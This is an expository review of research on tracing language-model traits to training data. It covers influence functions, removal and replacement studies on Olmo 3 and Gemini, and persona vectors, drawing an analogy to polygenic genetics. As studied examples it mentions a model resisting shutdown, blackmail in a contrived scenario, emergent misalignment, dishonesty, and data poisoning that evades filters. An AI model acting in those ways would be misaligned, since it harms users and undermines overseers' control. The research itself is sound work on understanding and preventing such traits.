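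Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues give a more favourable account of influence functions in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025). They prove that, under certain assumptions, these functions approximate the result of tracing an example's effect through a sufficiently long training run, even if no single set of weights is best.

### The first results for large language models

Roger Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, using the EK-FAC approximation on four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They scanned millions of training passages for each prompt and response they studied.

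For most prompts, the influence scores of the 500 highest-scoring passages, out of more than five million, followed a power law, which means that the number of passages above a given score falls by a constant factor each time the score doubles. For three prompts, the fitted tail was so heavy that its standard deviation was infinite. An effective number at q = 2 then depends mostly on the few largest scores and could change a lot if the researchers scanned more passages.

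Yet even the strongest passages had small effects. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would make the response about 2.7 times as probable. In the eight cases that Grosse and colleagues plotted, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. Raising the log-probability of a response by 50, for instance, would take 500 passages with a score of 0.1 each. The researchers concluded that the responses came from the combined contributions of many passages.

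The matches also became more abstract as models grew. In one response, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with this response but had little to do with its meaning, including one about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is reluctant to part from its crew, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. The size of a model can change which documents appear to be the sources of a response.

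These results have several limits. The responses came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the influence scores were for pretrained models, so they concern how a response became available to the assistant, not why the assistant gave it. The team searched only a fraction of the training data and included only some of each model's weights in the calculation. They also checked EK-FAC against the modest interpretation of influence, not against retraining, which shows that the approximation was reasonably accurate but not that removing the passages would have changed the behaviour.

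### How researchers check an attribution

The linear datamodeling score is a common check on attribution methods. Researchers retrain a model on random subsets of the training data and measure its behaviour each time. They then predict each result by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset. The score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results. Geneticists test a polygenic score in much the same way, by applying it to people who were not in the original study. Since both the polygenic score and this prediction are sums, a method does not do better on either check by capturing how examples or variants act in combination, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* points out.

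A removal test measures the effect of removing one chosen subset, the examples with the highest scores. Geneticists cannot do this with people, and their nearest equivalent is to reduce the activity of selected genes in cells. A method can do poorly on random subsets and still pass a removal test. Random subsets differ only slightly in their total influence, so the method's errors can easily exceed those differences, while errors tend to average out across thousands of high-scoring examples.

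Paulo and colleagues found that removing examples with high influence scores reduced misalignment, and they took several precautions in testing this. They trained 12 models on each filtered dataset, combining four sets of starting weights with three data orders. They compared the influence scores with the ratings of an ordinary classifier for harmful text, since an attribution method that needs a lot of computation should outperform a filter that needs little, as well as random removal. They also repeated some of the remaining data to keep the amount of training constant, because training for fewer steps could itself have changed the model. They calculated influence from half of the test questions and evaluated on all of them to rule out a circular result.

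Removing the top and bottom of a ranking does not test whether the scores in the middle are informative. Paulo and colleagues therefore sorted the examples by score, divided them into ten equal groups and trained models on each group alone. Misalignment rose fairly steadily from the lowest-scoring group to the highest, though not at every step, so the scores were informative across the whole range.

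### Differentiating through the whole training run

In an early study of language models, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues reported that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty over whether fine-tuning had converged. They also raised the deeper objection that a change in a model's weights does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

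Results from newer methods suggest that the approximations caused much of the trouble. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom save the intermediate states of a training run, then work backwards from the final behaviour through every step and add up how much each example contributed. This gives the exact derivative for that run without using the Hessian of the finished model. When they fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter language model and left out a random 1% of the data, the predictions correlated at 0.97 with the actual results. EK-FAC and another established method did no better than chance in that test.

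Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues compared four methods in *Bergson* (2026). They fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on different subsets, and predicted its loss on 50 test passages. The last column below is the squared correlation, a rough measure of the share of variance predicted.

| Method | What it uses | Correlation | Variance predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
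| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.98 | 96% |
| SOURCE | The training run in a few segments | 0.43 | 19% |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.30 | 9% |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.21 | 4% |

By the same measure, the best polygenic score for height predicts about 45% of the variance. EK-FAC is therefore much less accurate than a good polygenic score, and MAGIC is much more accurate, at least in this setting.

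MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and researchers must repeat most of this work for every behaviour they study. Its accuracy declines as they remove more data, since the derivative describes only small changes. It also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have small, regular effects, and standard procedures often need adjusting first. The language-model tests so far cover fine-tuning and measure loss on given texts, so they don't show whether the method would work as well for flattery or for pretraining.

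MAGIC also differs from a datamodel in what it predicts. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the data order, and predict how that particular model would have turned out with different data. *Position* distinguishes this from predicting the average outcome of reshuffling the data and retraining. Unlike this kind of attribution, a genetic association study can estimate only a variant's average effect across a population, not how much the variant contributed to one person's height. This difference may also explain part of EK-FAC's poor performance, because a method that captures average effects will miss the peculiarities of a single run.

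Other methods also estimate a document's average effect across training runs. *TRAK* (2023) combines gradients with the datamodel approach by averaging its scores over several models, each trained on a different random subset. *f-INE* builds training randomness into its definition of influence, and its scores varied 64% less across three seeds than those of a standard gradient method.

### A counterpart of heritability

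Heritability is an instance of a general statistic, the fraction of variance explained, as *Consistency of heritability estimation from summary statistics in high-dimensional linear models* (2025) notes. The same statistic can therefore apply to trained models. If researchers train many models on different selections of data and with different seeds, a trait will vary among them for both reasons. The counterpart of heritability, here called the data share, is:

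data share = data variance / (data variance + seed variance)

The data variance is the variance that would remain if researchers averaged each training set's results over many random seeds. The seed variance is the average variance among models trained on the same data. Ilyas and Engstrom describe this as fundamentally unattributable to data, because no attribution method can predict it without fixing the seed.

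Suppose researchers choose 20 training sets, train five models on each and score them all for flattery. If the scores of models that share a training set have a variance of 4, chance alone gives the averages of five models a variance of 4/5 = 0.8. If the 20 averages have a variance of 2.8, the data variance is about 2.8 − 0.8 = 2, and the data share of the total variance is 2/(2 + 4), or 33%.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much of the variation in a model trait like flattery comes from training data, but there are some measurements for benchmark scores. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for models trained on random selections from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. At 1.34 billion parameters, scores had a spread of 0.26 across data selections and 0.41 across training seeds. At 3.33 billion parameters,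 the spreads were 0.45 and 0.09. If these are standard deviations, data selection would account for about 29% of the variance at the smaller size and 96% at the larger. The difference probably means little, since there were only a few runs of each kind. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation extends from about half to six times the estimate.

Data share also depends on which training sets researchers compare, much as heritability depends on the population. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained small models on five random subsets of each of three large text collections. Models trained on subsets of the same collection differed little in accuracy, so the data share would be higher if the comparison included different collections.

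Comparing the two spreads can also mislead, because a change of data may set off the same random divergence as a change of seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the final loss of 300-million-parameter language models, training five for each source of randomness. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources acted independently, the combined figure would have been about 0.0105. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found the same pattern more clearly in image classifiers. Across 4,000 long training runs, varying the starting weights alone produced almost as much variation as varying every source of randomness.

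If any small disturbance can produce most of the seed variance, then so can replacing some documents, even if their content is irrelevant to the trait. The calculation above therefore needs several seeds for each training set. This variance also makes the effect of a single example hard to observe. Nguyen, Seo and Oh, in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023), retrained small image classifiers with individual training pictures left out. Even with training sets of only 150 or 500 pictures, the effect of one picture was often smaller than the variation between runs, though a few pictures had consistent effects.

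*Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that repeating training with different seeds takes too much compute at large scale, and proposes using the fluctuation of scores near the end of a single run instead. That may be adequate for estimating noise, but it can't be used to estimate the data variance.

A trait can depend heavily on the training data and still have a low data share. Suppose that training documents raise a flattery score by 50 points in total, and that researchers train models on random halves of them. If four documents contribute equally to the increase, a random half may contain anywhere from none to all of them, and the score has a standard deviation of 12.5 points across training sets. If a million documents contribute equally, almost every random half contains close to 500,000 of them, and the standard deviation is only 0.025 points. With a seed standard deviation of 1 point,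 the data share would be 99% in the first case and less than 0.1% in the second, although the full set of documents raises the score by 50 points in both.

This suggests a way to estimate the effective number of documents without identifying any of them. If effects add up and T is their total, then for random halves:

effective number at q = 2 = T² / (4 × data variance)

With T = 50 and a data standard deviation of 0.5 points, the result is 2,500 / (4 × 0.25) = 2,500 documents. For a trait that appears during fine-tuning, researchers could measure T by testing the model before and after. The estimate would be wrong if the trait levelled off once the model had trained on enough examples, because the documents' effects would then no longer be additive.

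Researchers can test that assumption by varying how much the training sets overlap. In genetics, narrow-sense heritability is the share of variance due to additive effects alone (*Estimating Broad Sense Heritability via Kernel Ridge Regression*, 2024), while broad-sense heritability also includes interactions. Comparing relatives helps to separate the two, because full siblings share half of the additive variance on average, but only a quarter of the variance from interactions between pairs of genes.

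Saunshi and colleagues use the same relationship for training sets. If two sets have a correlation of ρ in which examples they include, the covariance between the resulting models' scores is:

covariance = B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …

Here B₁ is the variance from additive effects, B₂ the variance from interactions between pairs of examples, and so on. If B₁ is 90 and B₂ is 10, two sets with ρ = 0.5 give a covariance of 45 + 2.5 = 47.5, whereas purely additive effects with the same total variance would give 50. Researchers can estimate how much of the data variance is additive by measuring the covariance at several degrees of overlap, without fitting a weight for any example. Jian Yang's team estimated the joint contribution of SNPs to height in a similar way. The number of training runs needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the number of examples, so this approach is far more practical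 than a full datamodel for a large training set.

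## Do language model traits come from a few training examples or from many?

If a trait depends on a few training examples, deleting them and retraining should remove it. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee tested this on seven traits of an Olmo 3 model in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They had assumed that deleting 5–10% of the fine-tuning data would be enough. For six of the traits, deleting the examples their methods selected generally worked no better than deleting examples at random.

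### The Olmo 3 removal study

Rosser and Lee started from the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after mid-training and before any post-training. Retraining on the full fine-tuning dataset dozens of times would have taken too much compute, so they used a 1% sample of about 25,000 examples that kept the dataset's proportions of code, reasoning and other categories. They trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added weights.

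They then picked seven behaviours that became more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- mentioning ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and steering the user elsewhere

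Each trait was tested with 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the responses. Four kinds of attribution method ranked all 25,000 examples for each trait.

| Method | What the score of a training example measures |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Estimated influence, from gradients and approximate curvature |
| Activation comparison | Whether fine-tuning shifts the model's activations in the same direction on this example as on questions that bring out the trait |
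| Probe | Whether the activations resemble those of responses that show the trait strongly, according to a simple classifier |
| Language-model judge | How much the example might encourage the trait, even indirectly, in the opinion of Gemini 3 Flash |

For each ranking, Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of examples, retrained the model and compared it with a model trained without the same number of randomly chosen examples. They repeated this with the top 25%. Removing 10% barely changed any trait except refusal, and removing 25% did not have a significantly larger effect than random removal. One method seemed to reduce mentions of ethical frameworks, but the resulting model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other trait, so its training run had probably gone badly.

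The result for validating feelings is the most surprising. Only about 50 of the examples (0.2%) combine the word "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern", and about 300 contain the word "feeling". A judge looking for this trait would presumably rank most of those 50 near the top. Yet deleting 2,500 examples did not reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid.

Rosser and Lee also trained some models only on coding problems and others only on reasoning and science problems. Every trait except refusal appeared, although the tendencies to use bold text and validate feelings were weaker. So a model fine-tuned only on coding problems can start presenting both sides of contested questions.

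By contrast, removing the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest reduced refusal, and adding the top 25% of those examples to the coding data brought it back. These examples therefore cause refusal, but there are about 6,000 of them, so its source is recognisable but not necessarily small. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, deleted a smaller share of an Olmo 2 model's fine-tuning data, the 2.5% with the most influence on refusal according to EK-FAC. The model's score on HarmBench, a test of whether models resist harmful requests, fell from 0.841 to 0.825, while random deletion lowered it more, to 0.806. Removing refusal may require deleting a large share of the data or choosing the examples with a better method than EK-FAC.

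The evidence on bold text is disputed. Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data and found that the model used bold just as often. A commenter on their post attempted a quick replication and reported that removing bold from the right part of the data did reduce it. The commenter also found bold text in 69% of the mid-trained model's responses, compared with 29% before fine-tuning and 96% after it in the original study. The commenter warned that the replication might contain subtle errors, but if the 69% figure is right, most of the model's tendency to use bold existed before fine-tuning.

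The reduced training set-up limits how far these results generalise. The full dataset is about a hundred times larger than the 25,000-example sample, and training on all of it could teach traits that the sample cannot. Rosser and Lee's model also gave a usable assistant-like answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 model, so some trait scores may reflect how well the model acted as an assistant at all.

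### A control with a known source

Removal can fail simply because the attribution methods are bad at finding causes. To check this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture produced emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not. They then used each method to select 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to delete.

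| How the examples to delete were chosen | Financial examples left | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation comparison | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0.00% |
| True labels | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe clearly worked. Each percentage comes from 800 responses and has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so EK-FAC did not clearly beat random deletion. EK-FAC left fewer financial examples than the activation method did, but twice as much misalignment. Either the examples it left had unusually strong effects, or the two training runs differed by chance.

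The control shows that the better methods can separate one kind of document from another. Because the source was half of the data, it does not show that they can find a handful of influential documents, and it does not test whether they can rank thousands of weak causes that have nothing visible in common. Goodfire's successful removal of suspect preference pairs also involved a large group of examples that a probe could recognise. So far, removal has worked when the source was a distinct kind of data, even if it contained thousands of examples.

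### Many small causes, or a trait that already existed

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. Fine-tuning may teach these traits through small contributions from nearly all the examples, in which case no 10% of them matters much. Alternatively, the mid-trained model may already have the traits as part of an assistant character, and fine-tuning may only make it adopt that character more consistently. Almost any assistant-like data could do this, including answers to programming problems.

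If the trait's causes are spread across the fine-tuning data, the trait resembles a polygenic one. If fine-tuning merely elicits a trait the model already had, the number of causes remains unknown, because the documents that formed the trait would be in the pretraining or mid-training data, which these experiments did not examine. The second possibility is especially plausible for Olmo 3 because its mid-training data already included Tulu 3, an instruction dataset that its developers later reused in building the fine-tuning data.

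Several comparisons support elicitation for most of the traits. The mid-trained model gave a usable assistant answer only 14.5% of the time, so Rosser and Lee compared its usable answers separately. They also tried starting its reasoning with "Okay,", as it often did on its own. Both changes moved its scores towards those of the fine-tuned model, and for some traits the gap closed. A gap remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings, the three traits that were also weaker after training on code alone.

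In another test, researchers cut off the fine-tuned model's responses just before a trait appeared and had each model continue from there. The mid-trained model mostly showed the same traits, but it did not refuse requests or validate feelings. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the model to validate feelings, although no method found examples whose removal stopped this behavior. Many small causes explain this trait better than elicitation does.

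Rosser and Lee also repeated part of the study with the Olmo 3 model from before mid-training. If mid-training had formed the traits, filtering the fine-tuning data should work better on this earlier model. It did work somewhat better, especially when they removed 10% of the data to make the model validate feelings less. Training on a narrow set of data also reproduced the traits less fully than it had in the later model. Both results fit the idea that fine-tuning elicits traits formed in mid-training. But models with lower trait scores often gave worse answers overall, so filtering may have lowered the scores partly by making the model a worse assistant.

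Google DeepMind divides the possibilities further, into seven hypotheses. For example, a filter might miss mild versions of a trait, which then grow stronger. The fine-tuning prompts might also leave some behaviour unspecified, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Training after supervised fine-tuning seems to matter less, at least for Gemini. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compared production models with models that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and found them very similar on safety tests. This narrows the search to those two stages but doesn't show how much each contributes.

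The coding result alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning teaches a trait or elicits it, because each programming answer might faintly encourage the trait. A better test keeps the prompts and the starting model the same but changes who wrote the answers. If the answers carry the trait, answers from a model without it should not produce it, whereas if any competent answers elicit the trait, changing the writer should make little difference.

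Comparing models trained on random halves of the data would not distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, the choice of half would matter little, so the models would barely differ. The formula that estimates an effective number from the variance between such models would therefore give a very large number in both cases, even if the trait came entirely from three documents in pretraining.

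### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind ran a test of this kind on three Gemini traits. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash model on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo data. One version used answers from a more capable Gemini model, and another used Olmo's original answers, which came from models outside Google. Two traits, doubting that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario, persisted with the Gemini answers but not with the Olmo ones. These traits therefore depend on the content of the answers, and generic fine-tuning does not simply elicit them. The third trait, negative emotion, depended on the prompts but hardly at all on which model wrote the answers.

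The researchers then mixed the two sets of answers at random. Doubts about the date increased smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, as one would expect if they had many small causes. Blackmail appeared at a smaller share of Gemini answers and varied more erratically.

Small groups of prompts nevertheless had large effects. For 734 prompts, one of the two answers mentioned a date. Training on Gemini answers for those prompts and Olmo answers for the rest was enough to produce doubts about the date, and doing the reverse was enough to prevent them. The 540 prompts whose answers involved role play had the same effects on blackmail. But deleting either group and keeping the remaining Gemini answers barely changed the corresponding trait.

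A group of examples can therefore control a trait without being its only source. One explanation is that deleting the examples leaves the model with no guidance on dates, so it generalises from the other Gemini answers, whereas replacing them gives it contrary guidance. Google DeepMind does not know whether the remaining influence comes from milder versions of the behaviour or from a general impression of Gemini's character.

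Arthur Conmy found the same pattern with openly available models in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (2026). Training a Nemotron model on a Gemma model's answers to 20,000 prompts raised its rate of blackmail from about 5% to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26.2%. Keeping those prompts but replacing their answers with answers from a model that rarely blackmailed reduced it to 8.7%.

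Conmy also trained a small Llama model on answers from a Qwen model that repeats Chinese state positions. A filter found only four China-sensitive examples among the 20,000 training examples. Even after Conmy removed them, the Llama model denied about 35% of a set of documented facts on topics such as Tiananmen, compared with about 1% before training. Adding 660 China-related prompts with honest answers reduced this to about 5%. Early follow-up work suggests that general political content may be responsible, so the denials may come from a recognisable group of examples that the filter was not designed to detect.

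A model can also pass on a preference, such as the one for owls, through data that seems unrelated to it. In the experiments that Anthropic describes, teacher and student started from the same initial model. Gemini's traits, however, passed between models with different starting weights. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a related form of data poisoning that filtering does not stop, and *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* adds that it works across model families. Conmy questions whether the filters in that research caught indirect associations, such as rain or fish and chips with London. If they did not, the data may contain many faint but ordinary clues.

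Luo and colleagues found the same difference between deletion and replacement for abstention, which means declining to answer unanswerable questions. They used four models with one to seven billion parameters and selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data by influence. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the answers in the selected examples shifted abstention in the intended direction, and by much more than rewriting random answers did, so the selected examples were relevant to abstention.

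The same held for refusal. Rewriting the selected answers to comply with requests lowered the HarmBench score from 0.841 to 0.416, while rewriting random examples the same way lowered it to 0.631. Rewriting the selected answers as refusals raised the score slightly, but the model then refused many more harmless requests.

Rewriting an answer shows how a different answer to that prompt could change the model, which may have little to do with how much the original answer contributed. Similarly, disabling a gene in a laboratory cell shows what the gene can affect, while heritability depends on the variants that people actually carry. Rewriting answers is therefore a good way to find examples that can change a trait, but it can't count the trait's existing causes.

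### How unequal are the examples?

Emergent misalignment is easier to study because researchers know which data caused it. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, then removed a fifth of them in different ways.

| Training data | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| Random 20% removed | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% removed | about 40% |
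| Least influential 20% removed | almost 55% |

The examples clearly differ in their effects, since removing 1,180 of them can lower or raise the misalignment rate depending on which ones are removed. But the effects aren't additive. If they were, removing a random fifth of the data would have removed about a fifth of the misalignment, or nine percentage points, but it removed almost none.

Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. The rate was 60% with one selection of 5% and 20% with another. A single pass through 1% of the data had little effect, but repeating the most influential 1%, or 59 examples, for as many steps as the full training run recovered most of the misalignment. So 59 examples can be enough to cause a trait that persists even after deleting the 1,180 most influential ones. Whether such a trait comes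 from few examples or many depends on whether we count how many are enough to cause it or how many we would have to delete to remove it.

Paulo and colleagues divided the data into tenths by influence and trained a separate model on each. The results showed no clear boundary between harmful and harmless examples. The most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential produced about 20 points less. The effects of the other tenths were graded between these two, much like the effects of genetic variants.

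It is hard to judge an example's influence by reading it. Examples with plainly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have higher influence scores. One of the most influential told a mobile developer who wanted to move into research to wait for an invitation to join NASA as a lead scientist. One of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But selecting data by these qualities changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence score.

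EK-FAC also performed better in Paulo and colleagues' experiment than in Rosser and Lee's financial control. With an equal mixture of good and bad advice, an ordinary safety classifier distinguished the two better, but filtering by EK-FAC reduced misalignment slightly more. Paulo and colleagues averaged over 12 training runs and built their estimate from rated responses, and either choice might explain EK-FAC's better result. Its poor result in the financial control is therefore not strong evidence against influence functions in general.

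The influence scores transferred only partly between models. Scores from different training runs of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering a model's data with another model's scores worked to some extent, but usually less well than filtering with its own. Polygenic scores also lose accuracy in new populations, partly because correlations between neighbouring variants differ. The bad-advice models trained on identical examples, so differences in the data can't explain why their scores differed. An example's influence must therefore depend on the model as well as on the example's content.

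### Facts and reasoning

The number of sources might also depend on the kind of behaviour. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones. For each of two models, they took 40 questions of each kind and used EK-FAC to rank five million pretraining passages by their influence on the model's answers.

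For factual questions, the answer often appeared among the 500 most influential passages, in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For mathematical questions, the answer appeared there in about 7% of cases for the smaller model and none for the larger one, even though many of the intermediate results appeared elsewhere in the data. The influential passages for these questions tended to show how to solve a similar problem. For example, passages with a formula or code for the slope of a line ranked in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions in the larger model.

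The same passages also tended to influence the model's answers to different problems of the same type, while each factual question mostly had its own influential passages. A disposition such as flattery is more like a way of solving problems than like a fact, so model traits might also come from general sources that are only loosely related to any particular response.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning has more sources than factual recall. Relative to how much information the answer contained, individual passages generally had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. Yet in the larger model, the most influential passages accounted for a greater share of the total influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. The strength of a behaviour's causes does not determine their effective number, because both weak and strong causes can be nearly equal or very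 unequal. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a fact may need to appear many times in the training data before a model memorises it, which would spread the influence on a factual answer over many passages. They also warn that noise could have produced the difference in concentration.

The study covered only a sample of the pretraining data and none of the fine-tuning data. The sample could have missed a few decisive passages, though the researchers think that is unlikely for arithmetic this simple.

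### Small datasets with large effects

Training on a small dataset can change a model's behaviour far outside the dataset's subject. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported several cases of this, which they call weird generalization. A model fine-tuned on outdated names for birds behaved as if it were the nineteenth century. Another learned the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film, but adopted the murderous goals of the one in the first film when told that the year was 1984. In their abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), they warn that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent such effects.

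A comment on that page offers a plausible explanation for the bird names. Pretraining data contains many nineteenth-century speakers, but presumably none who sound nineteenth-century only when naming birds, so the simplest change that fits the new data is for the model to adopt the whole character. If so, a small dataset can have a large effect because the model already learned most of the content in pretraining. Elicitation is a plausible explanation in the Olmo 3 study for the same reason.

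Such cases are easy to construct. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to produce 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. Each dataset increased one of eight behaviours in a small model. Many looked like ordinary fine-tuning data. For example, training on one set of everyday questions and answers made the model respond to criticism with repetitive apologies. Machine-learning researchers who read a selection of the datasets guessed their effects correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

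In 72% of cases, the dataset also increased the same behaviour in all five other models that Ye and colleagues tested. A dataset's effect may therefore be more consistent across models than the ranking of the examples within it, which transferred poorly in the experiments on bad advice.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the earlier cases were not rare coincidences. But finding thousands of datasets through a deliberate search does not show how often developers would assemble one by accident. Many of the effects were modest, some did not recur when the researchers repeated the training, and most of the datasets changed more than one behaviour.

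These datasets resemble rare genetic variants with large effects. LDL cholesterol levels are polygenic, even though a single mutation can change them severely. Similarly, the fact that a model can acquire a nineteenth-century character from a list of birds is not evidence that ordinary traits, such as presenting both sides, come from a few training examples.

The comparison has two weaknesses. A rare mutation is a single variant, but 150 examples may have a large effect only together, with each contributing a small part. A mutation also acts alongside the rest of the genome, while these datasets made up all of the fine-tuning data. Researchers would have to mix them into a normal fine-tuning set to find out whether their effects persist.

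Two results suggest that a small part of the training data can sometimes change a model's traits. In Google DeepMind's experiments, using Gemini answers for 89 of 10,000 prompts, all 89 of which involved refusals, increased blackmail. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset for teaching business skills had made the model more dishonest. That dataset was one part of a much larger training process, and it looked ordinary and unrelated to honesty.

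## Do language models have a counterpart of core genes?

Training on a list of old bird names can give a model a nineteenth-century character because pretraining has already taught it what such a character is like. Ordinary traits such as flattery might arise in a similar way, with thousands of documents each having a slight effect by shifting a few representations the model already has. Thousands of peripheral genes likewise affect haemoglobin partly by changing the activity of HBA1. In this omnigenic analogy, training documents correspond to variants and persona features to core genes.

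### What the omnigenic reading predicts

The formula for a variant's total effect carries over directly:

effect of one document = α₁γ₁ + α₂γ₂ + … + α_Mγ_M

Here α₁ is how far the document shifts the first feature, γ₁ is how much the trait changes per unit of that feature, and M is the number of features that directly affect the trait.

Researchers can steer a model by adding a feature to its activations while it writes. If a trait depends on a single feature, steering should have a large effect on it even when no single training document does. Suppose that flattery depends on one feature, and that each unit of it raises a flattery score by 10 points. If each of 5,000 documents shifts the feature by 0.001 units, each adds only 0.01 points, but together they add 50. Deleting 500 of them would lower the score by only 5 points, while a researcher could add the full 50 without any training by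 steering with five units of the feature.

Traits that share a feature should also change together. If one unit of the feature raises a flattery score by 10 points and a dishonesty score by 4, every document that adds 0.01 points to flattery adds 0.004 to dishonesty. With several shared features, the ratio would vary from document to document, so the two traits would be only imperfectly correlated.

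The most demanding prediction is that the documents should leave both traits unchanged if researchers hold the feature at its original value throughout training, because the documents can affect the traits only through the feature.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a simple way to find such features in 2025, which Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues describe in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). Researchers prompt a model to act out a trait, such as evil, and then its opposite. A second model scores the responses, and the researchers keep the coherent ones that clearly show the intended behaviour. They average the model's activations over each set of responses and subtract one average from the other. The result is a persona vector, a direction in activation space that they can use to steer the model.

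Chen's team also used these vectors to judge training data before training on it. *Concept Influence* gives their formula:

projection difference = v · (a_training − a_own)

Here v is the persona vector, a_training is the model's average activation on the response in the training data, and a_own is its average activation on the response it would have given to the same prompt. If the training response lies 3 units along the vector and the model's own response lies 1 unit along it, the difference is 2, so training on the example should shift the model towards the trait. Averaging this difference over a dataset predicts the model's shift after training. Subtracting the model's own response matters because training on a flattering answer has little effect on a model that would have flattered just as much anyway.

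Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four persona vectors (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3's pretraining. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens, although humour had barely formed by the end of it. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

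This makes it more plausible that fine-tuning often elicits traits formed earlier. It also means that some documents may help build a feature, while later ones only shift it. The later documents resemble genetic variants, which change the activity of core genes that are already there.

### Single features in four open models

Vetter and colleagues searched for persona features in four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, using 5,400 examples per run, and fine-tuned a second copy on good advice about the same subject. The models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions in 17% to 35% of cases, while those trained on good advice almost never did.

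To see what had changed inside the models, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They compared each feature's average activity in the two copies, so that changes due only to reading about medicine or law would cancel out. Between 7% and 27% of the features had changed, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total change. The features that became more active included those for sarcasm, manipulation, role play and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

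The researchers picked 25 to 39 features per model by reading descriptions of the 200 that increased most and the 200 that decreased most for each subject. They then steered the well-behaved models with the features they picked.

| Model | Features chosen | Features that induced misalignment | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers when steered | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
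| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The steering results include only settings in which at most 10% of answers were incoherent. The effect is specific to the chosen features. In the three smaller models, these features induced misalignment in 2% to 5% of answers, while features drawn at random from the same lists did so in at most 0.2% on average.

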